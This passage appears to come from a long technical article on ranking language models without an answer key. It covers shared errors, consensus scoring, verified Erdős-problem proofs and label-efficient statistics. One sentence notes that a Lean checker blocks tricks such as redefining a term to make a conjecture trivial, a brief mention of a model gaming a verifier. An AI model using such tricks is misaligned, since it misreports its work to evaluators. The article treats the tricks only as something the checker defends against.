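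In a smaller test of Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent but less accurate than Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%), a difference of about two of the 48 questions. The mismatch between consistency and accuracy was clearer on the eye charts, where Gemini in fast mode gave a single direction for the whole of a uniform chart in 96% of trials but had an overall accuracy of 43%.

Self-agreement is therefore a poor way to rank models. Comparing each model only with others doesn't help if they share its errors. Ding examined whether models share errors by comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance level in the table accounts for each model's preference for certain option letters.

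| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong answer | Rate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Opus is not statistically significant. But they are large enough to affect a score. If GPT-4.1's answers served as the key, Haiku and Sonnet would each get credit for ten wrong answers and Opus for six. That difference would put Opus almost nine percentage points behind for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

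All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions. On one of these, they all answered D while the key lists B, so the key may be wrong. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, and describes the comparison between families as exploratory.

### Do better models share more errors?

The largest measurements of shared errors come from Kim and colleagues. They used a regression to separate the effects of accuracy and developer on h, the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The table gives the values of h that their coefficients imply for two models from different developers, with the other factors held constant.

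| Accuracy of both models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.74 | 0.45 |

On HELM, accuracy affects shared errors far more than the developer does, and having the same developer adds only 0.02. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same developer adds 0.07 and the same base architecture another 0.08, so together they matter more than accuracy. A ranker can reduce shared errors by choosing models from different developers, but this would help little on HELM.

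When 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, Kim and colleagues again found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, but the effect of sharing a developer was not statistically significant.

The HELM increase is large enough to affect a ranking. As h rises from 0.52 to 0.74, the share of joint misses needed for two rivals to outvote a perfect model, 1/(1 + h), falls from 66% to 58%.

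It is less clear that better models reach their answers in more similar ways. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss are more likely to have an especially tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, good models that agree on the true answer count as sharing an error. Both effects would raise h as accuracy improves, even if the models were no more alike than before.

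Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, takes the amount by which agreement exceeds their baseline for independent models and divides it by the largest possible excess. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly choose different options can still count as similar.

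In one study of judge models, Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked free-text answers without an answer key and judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. The judges marked answers rather than comparing them with their own, so the result is only indirect evidence about rankings based on agreement.

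Newer models may agree with one another more even on tasks with no right answer. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models from 11 developers pick the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. They counted the sentences that two models both picked, subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length, and divided by the number that each model picked.

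Agreement beyond chance on which sentences to pick was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Each model picks 14 sentences in a document of typical length, so the number of shared sentences beyond chance rose from 0.8 to 2.5. Agreement between two human readers of the same documents was only 0.040.

Time alone may not explain the increase, because the 2026 models in the sample are mostly closed and more of them are frontier models. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared several OpenAI models released over a few months, they found no steady rise. They also found that sharing a developer made little difference to agreement among recent models. Three versions of GPT-5.6 agreed with one another at 0.204, and GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 at 0.203.

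The task has no correct answer, so none of the agreement is shared error. But agreement reached 0.164 for pairs of frontier models and only 0.041 for pairs of small models, so ranking by average agreement would probably put the frontier models first, even though no model can be more accurate than another on this task. Shared preferences may also explain some of the link between agreement and capability on tasks that do have correct answers.

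### Pools with one model far ahead

None of these studies tested a consensus ranking on a pool with one model far ahead of the rest. In the experiments by de-Marcos and colleagues, the best model led the second by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. On the eye charts, the top two combinations were 0.4 points apart. The triplet experiments varied how widely the models in a pool were spread, but not how far the best one led.

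In fast mode on the eye charts, GPT had an accuracy of 97.0%, followed by Claude at 76.3%, Grok at 64.1% and Gemini at 43.0%. But the eye-chart study compared these results with a consensus that included the thinking modes, where Grok reached 96.6% and GPT 93.3%, so GPT's fast-mode answers had strong support in that consensus.

With only the four fast modes in the pool, GPT would probably still have come first, because the others mostly failed on different charts. Claude read the left and down charts almost perfectly, Grok got more than half of each chart right, and Gemini was reliable only when the Es pointed right. GPT would have been at risk on the up chart, which Claude and Gemini misread completely and where Grok got about 36% of the symbols wrong. Where Grok was wrong, GPT would usually have been the only model with the right answer, and any two of the others could have outvoted it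 by choosing the same wrong direction.

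## Telling a capability leader from a faulty model

Someone who saw the four models' answers to the up chart but not the chart itself could not tell whether GPT was reading it correctly or making errors the other models didn't make. The same is true of any set of questions, because the models' answers are always consistent with more than one answer key.

### One table of answers, two keys

In this invented example, four models answer eight questions with four options each. The last two columns are both possible answer keys.

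| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model X | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | D | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | A | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | C | C | C | C | C |
| 6 | B | B | B | D | D | B |
| 7 | C | C | C | A | A | C |
| 8 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| Correct with key 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | | |
| Correct with key 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | | |

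Model X answers every question correctly under key 1, twice as many as any other model, but is the worst of the four under key 2. The agreement rates don't depend on the key, so they are the same in both cases. Models 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another on six questions and with X on four. A method that uses only these answers must return the same ranking for both keys, so it is wrong for one of them, and adding more questions with the same pattern would not fix this.

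Assuming that the models beat guessing overall doesn't help either, because with either key every model gets at least half the questions right, which is twice the guessing level. Which key is right depends on whether models 1, 2 and 3 beat guessing on questions 6 to 8. Each ranking method makes an assumption relevant to this.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Average agreement | Where models differ in accuracy, the rest of the pool does better than guessing |
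| Consensus score | The most common answer is usually right where models disagree |
| Triplet rule | The two models that agree most are the two best |
| Competence weights | Errors are independent, so three models rarely give the same wrong answer |
| ReasonerRank | Most of the models with the highest reasoning scores are right |

The first three methods put X last, as do competence weights that start out equal. This ranking would be sensible if errors were independent and spread evenly, because the eight rows would then be about 7,000 times more likely under key 2 than under key 1, with each model's accuracy set to its best-fitting value. But if the three models learned the same misconception, their matching answers count for little more than one vote, and the odds are roughly even. ReasonerRank could choose key 1 only if X dominated its top group, and its reasoning scores are a weak basis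 for that.

Real data can also lead a method to the wrong solution. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) had two judge models mark the answers of 19 language models without a key, then tried to infer the true order from the marks. On MMLU-Pro, one version of their statistical model estimated that the judges approved 84% of the wrong answers and only 63% of the right ones. It had swapped right and wrong, and its ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.89 with the true one. The marks alone could not rule out this solution. When the researchers added the requirement that judges favour better answers, the correlation was 0.94.

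They also prove that, with right-or-wrong marks and unlimited data, even a poor judge ranks models correctly if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every model. With three or more grades, such as partial credit, these conditions are not enough. A consensus answer used as the judge does not have equal error rates, because it is more likely to mark a wrong answer right when the answer comes from a typical model (the w_i term in the consensus-score identity).

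To choose between the keys, a ranker needs information that isn't in the table. Asking the models to predict one another's answers would provide more information, but it would still come from the models.

### GPT-6 Astra and 68 open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) gives a real example of a model succeeding alone. The benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance.

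Five models made one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, about the colouring of infinite graphs, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 ran out of budget on every problem without producing a verified proof.

Agreement scoring would give Astra no credit for its two solutions, because there were no other solutions to match. If a blank matches nothing, all five models tie with an average-agreement score of zero. If the ranker instead treats all blanks as the same answer, the other four models agree with one another on all 68 problems and with Astra on 66. They each score 0.993 and Astra scores 0.971, so Astra ranks last even though it is the only model that solved any problems.

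No other model gave a rival answer here, so the lost credit didn't come from a shared error. If the models had only had to state whether each conjecture was true, those that followed the literature might well have agreed on a wrong answer. The mathematicians who posed problem 74 suspected that the graphs they were asking about exist, but Astra proved that in some cases they don't.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) checked each model's solutions independently of other models' answers. Each model had to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean. The program Comparator compiled the submission in isolation, confirmed that it proved exactly the given statement from Lean's standard axioms, and replayed the proof through Lean's core checker. This blocks tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

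Someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten other mathematical results from Astra. Each problem needs this check only once, however many models attempt it. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

The check proves that Astra solved two problems the others did not. It is much weaker evidence that Astra would solve more problems on a new set. Suppose two models are equally good and exactly one of them solves each of two problems. Half the time, the same model will solve both. Later runs make luck an unlikely explanation for Astra's success, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but the benchmark gave the other models only one attempt each.

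### Patterns that might identify a leader

A good model should agree more with strong models than with weak ones. The ranker can check this if earlier tests show how strong some of the other models are. If errors are independent, a model's agreement with the others increases with their strength at a rate proportional to its own competence, and a model that answers at random shows no increase.

But a copy of a strong model can do better on this test than a perfect model. Suppose that a strong model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weak model gets 50 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. A perfect model agrees with the strong model on 80 questions and with the weak model on 50, a rise of 30. A copy of the strong model agrees with the strong model on all 100. If the strong and weak models also give the same wrong answer to ten questions, the copy agrees with the weak model on 60,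 so its rise is 40 even though it is only 80% accurate. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests that models that aren't copies could have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

A model that agrees with the others on easy questions and departs from them only on hard ones may be a capability leader, but it may also be a model that knows the basics and makes up wrong answers to the rest.

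The ranker also has no clear way to identify the hard questions. Without a key, the obvious measure of difficulty is how much the models disagree. In the table, models 1, 2 and 3 split on questions 3 to 5, which would therefore count as hard, and are unanimous on questions 6 to 8, which would count as easy. X agrees with the majority on all the hard questions and departs from it only on easy ones, so it would look faulty even if key 1 were right.

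Stable answers are no better a sign that a model is right, since Gemini misread the eye charts consistently. A model can also reach a correct solution in only some of its attempts. Astra solved three more problems when Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and various changes to the setup.

| Problem | Verified result | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
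| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

A ranker who trusted only results that recur in most attempts would have rejected the last three, all of which are correct. Astra's failures were much more consistent, with no solutions in 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. Agreement may be more informative when repeated attempts reach the same result by different routes. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Different arguments are less likely to contain the same mistake, although they could still all start from the same false assumption.

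Finally, other models might later give the same answer as the outlying model. This happened with one of the ten results from its unreleased model Astra that OpenAI announced in August 2026, a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which had been an open question in abstract algebra. A comment quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved it too. That supports Astra's answer but weakens the case that Astra was ahead. The commenter takes this as a sign that some of the results had been within reach of existing models, and that perhaps nobody had asked them the right question.

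Adoption also stops being independent evidence once a solution is public. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The models Epoch AI had evaluated by then had published knowledge cutoffs of June or earlier, before any of these solutions existed. A model trained later may give Astra's answer because the answer was in its training data. A wrong answer can also spread through training data, for instance if a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a popular one.

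### Proofs and tests for some of the questions

A partial key is usually enough to learn something about the outlier. Suppose question 6 in the table asks for the factors of a large number, so a computer can check the answers. If X's answer passes, the other three models share an error and key 2 is wrong. X could still be wrong on questions 7 and 8, but the other models' agreement there is now much weaker evidence that they are right. If the majority's answer passes, X isn't perfect, and there is much less reason to suspect that the other three share a misconception.

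Many questions have answers that are harder to check. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, and Adamczewski and Bloom list several difficulties with benchmarks that avoid proofs. One such benchmark, HorizonMath, accepts a formula if it matches a known number to high precision, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Epoch AI's own set of open problems has a checking program written for each problem. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped two problems because their programs might not accept correct solutions.

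A Lean proof is conclusive when it passes, but the absence of one is weak evidence against a model, which may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI lists the difficulty of translation as a limitation of all benchmarks of this type. A ranking based on verified proofs therefore partly measures skill at writing Lean, and the model that is best at mathematics could rank below one that is better at programming.

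The usual way to check software is to run it on test cases. A wrong program can pass if no test covers an input on which it fails, so passing is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. It is still stronger evidence than agreement among models, as long as the tests don't come from the same models.

Human experts can judge what machines can't, but this takes a lot of work, which must be repeated for every new system. In the second round of a project called First Proof, thirty referees reviewed 39 written proofs by four AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof.

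OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 allows a rough comparison between proofs with and without a machine check. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports three withdrawals so far, all from the group without Lean proofs. This is what we would expect if machine checking removes most errors, but three is a small number and mathematicians have had little time to look for more.

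### Labelling the questions that separate models

If machine checks aren't available, someone can label a few questions by hand, preferably the most informative ones. *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing them, based on how examiners find test items that distinguish good students from poor ones.

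1. Take the most common answer to each question as its provisional label.
2. Rank the models by how often they match these labels, and pick out the top 27% and the bottom 27%.
3. For each question, subtract the number of bottom models that match the provisional label from the number of top models that do.
4. Keep the quarter of the questions with the largest differences.
5. Pick questions from this quarter at random, label them correctly, and rank the models by their accuracy on them.

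Meng and colleagues tested the method on 80 image classifiers from GitHub. The classifiers sorted pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), with 10,000 test images in each set. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the true ranking, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Labels | MNIST, random | MNIST, selected | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, selected | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected |
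|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.298 | 0.578 | 0.533 | 0.790 |
| 90 | 0.628 | 0.708 | 0.386 | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.872 |
| 180 | 0.659 | 0.788 | 0.532 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.904 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 35 selected labels gave a better ranking than 180 random ones. The top of the ranking was harder to recover. With 180 selected labels on MNIST, where most classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, the estimated top ten contained only six or seven of the true top ten.

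But ranking the classifiers by agreement with the majority vote, which needs no labels, did better than the selection method until that method had about 105 labels. The vote was right on 99% of the MNIST images, 94% of Fashion-MNIST and 86% of CIFAR-10, so these pools suit consensus scoring. The comparison could turn out very differently in a pool whose classifiers share many errors.

The majority vote also affects which questions get labeled, and whether that harms a leader depends on where the vote ranks it. In the table with two keys, X is the bottom model, so questions 6 to 8 have the largest differences and the method labels two of them. The correct labels then put X first if key 1 is right and last if key 2 is right. In a larger pool, a leader that matches the vote on most questions might be in the top group. If it alone gets a question right and every other model makes the same error,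 that question then has a slightly negative difference, and the method will almost never select it.

### How many labels two models need

A ranker who has narrowed the choice to two models can label just the questions they answer differently. Finding these questions only requires comparing outputs. In the table, models 1 and X answer questions 5 to 8 differently, and labels for those four would be enough to decide between the keys.

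The gap in accuracy between two models depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If both give the same answer, they both gain a point or both gain nothing. If they give different wrong answers, neither gains a point, so labeling that question doesn't help to rank them.

Let g be the share of these informative questions that the better model gets right. If the models are equally good, g is 0.5. A two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about

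(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(g(1 − g)))² / (g − 0.5)²

informative questions. For g = 0.7, this is (0.98 + 0.385)²/0.04, or about 47. An exact binomial test needs about two more. If exactly one model is right on 10% of all questions, a ranker who labels questions at random has to label about 470 to find 47 informative ones.

The last column of the next table covers the case where the models also give different wrong answers to another 5% of all questions. Disputed questions are then 15% of the total, and two-thirds of them are informative.

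| g | Gap in accuracy | Informative questions needed | Labels at random | Labels on disputed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 points | 194 | 1,940 | 291 |
| 0.7 | 4 points | 47 | 470 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 6 points | 20 | 200 | 30 |

For g = 0.7, labeling only disputed questions saves about 400 labels. The saving shrinks on hard questions, where both models are often wrong. If they gave different wrong answers to 20% of all questions instead of 5%, only one disputed question in three would be informative, and the ranker would need 141 labels. On yes/no questions, every dispute is informative because one of the two answers must be right.

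Comparing two models can identify the capability leader only if the leader is one of them. Choosing the two by their agreement scores may exclude it. It seems safer to compare the model with the best agreement score against the most promising outlier, even if that outlier's score is low.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct automatic scores for a much larger set. For each labelled question, the ranker subtracts the automatic score from the true one, and then adds the average difference to the average automatic score over all questions. If the automatic score is a match with the consensus, the estimate of model i's accuracy is

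C_i + the average of (correct − matches the consensus) over the labelled questions,

where "correct" and "matches the consensus" are each 1 or 0. The average difference estimates u_i − w_i, the amount by which accuracy exceeds the consensus score. The labelled questions must be a random sample, or the ranker must correct for how it chose them.

The estimate is right on average even if the consensus is bad, but it can be very noisy. In the earlier example, a perfect model has a consensus score of 0.80, while a typical model has an accuracy of 0.76 and a consensus score of 0.94. If the same proportions hold on a very large set of questions, the accuracy gap estimated from 50 random labels alone has a standard error of 6.0 percentage points. Adding the consensus scores raises the standard error to 10.9 points, because the labels are then needed to correct a large error as well as measure the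 gap.

Newer versions of the method therefore multiply the automatic scores by a weight estimated from the data. If the scores are useless, the weight goes to zero and the estimate depends only on the labels. In this example the best weight is about −0.5. Consensus scoring rates the typical model higher exactly where the perfect model is better, so a negative weight reduces the standard error, to 5.0 points.

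The weight also helps on real data. On a set of human preferences with 100 labels, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that the weighted version had less than a third of the mean squared error of the plain one, though it saved only about 3% of the labels. Better automatic scores can save more. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human labels with a language model's judgements on a product-search benchmark and reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Matching that with labels alone would have required about 48. Divekar also used 100 labels to choose the best of three versions of a working search system, and a test on live customers confirmed the choice.

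Choosing the weight from the same few labels used for the estimate can make the results look more certain than they are. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value less often than intervals from labels alone. Choosing the weight on one part of the labels and applying it to the rest largely avoided this.

Vossler and colleagues tested how well the method ranks language models when 5% of the answers are labeled. Coverage in the table is the share of models whose true rank fell inside the method's 95% interval. Their own method uses no labels but allows for uncertainty about how good the judges are.

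| Method | GPQA, correlation | GPQA, coverage | Omni-MATH, correlation | Omni-MATH, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of judges' marks, no labels | 0.922 | 0.556 | 0.767 | 0.368 |
| Vossler and colleagues' method, no labels | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 5% labels | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.789 | 0.895 |

On GPQA, the labels made the ranking worse than a simple average of the judges' marks, because the judges already ranked these models well and a correction based on so few labels mostly added noise. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the correlations were all about the same. The true ranking there also came from a judge model, which had the reference solutions. The labels did make the intervals far more realistic than those from the judges' average, which makes it easier to tell when first place is still uncertain.

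Even a lot of human feedback can leave it uncertain which model ranks first. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. Platforms like Arena often use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, so Sargent and colleagues give more weight to votes on pairs that the platform was unlikely to pick. Combining this weighting with a judge model's predictions cut costs by up to 53% in their synthetic tests. They also prove that the platform must keep comparing some pairs at random as long as the judge is imperfect. If it stopped testing a model that the judge rated poorly, it could not find out that the judge was wrong.
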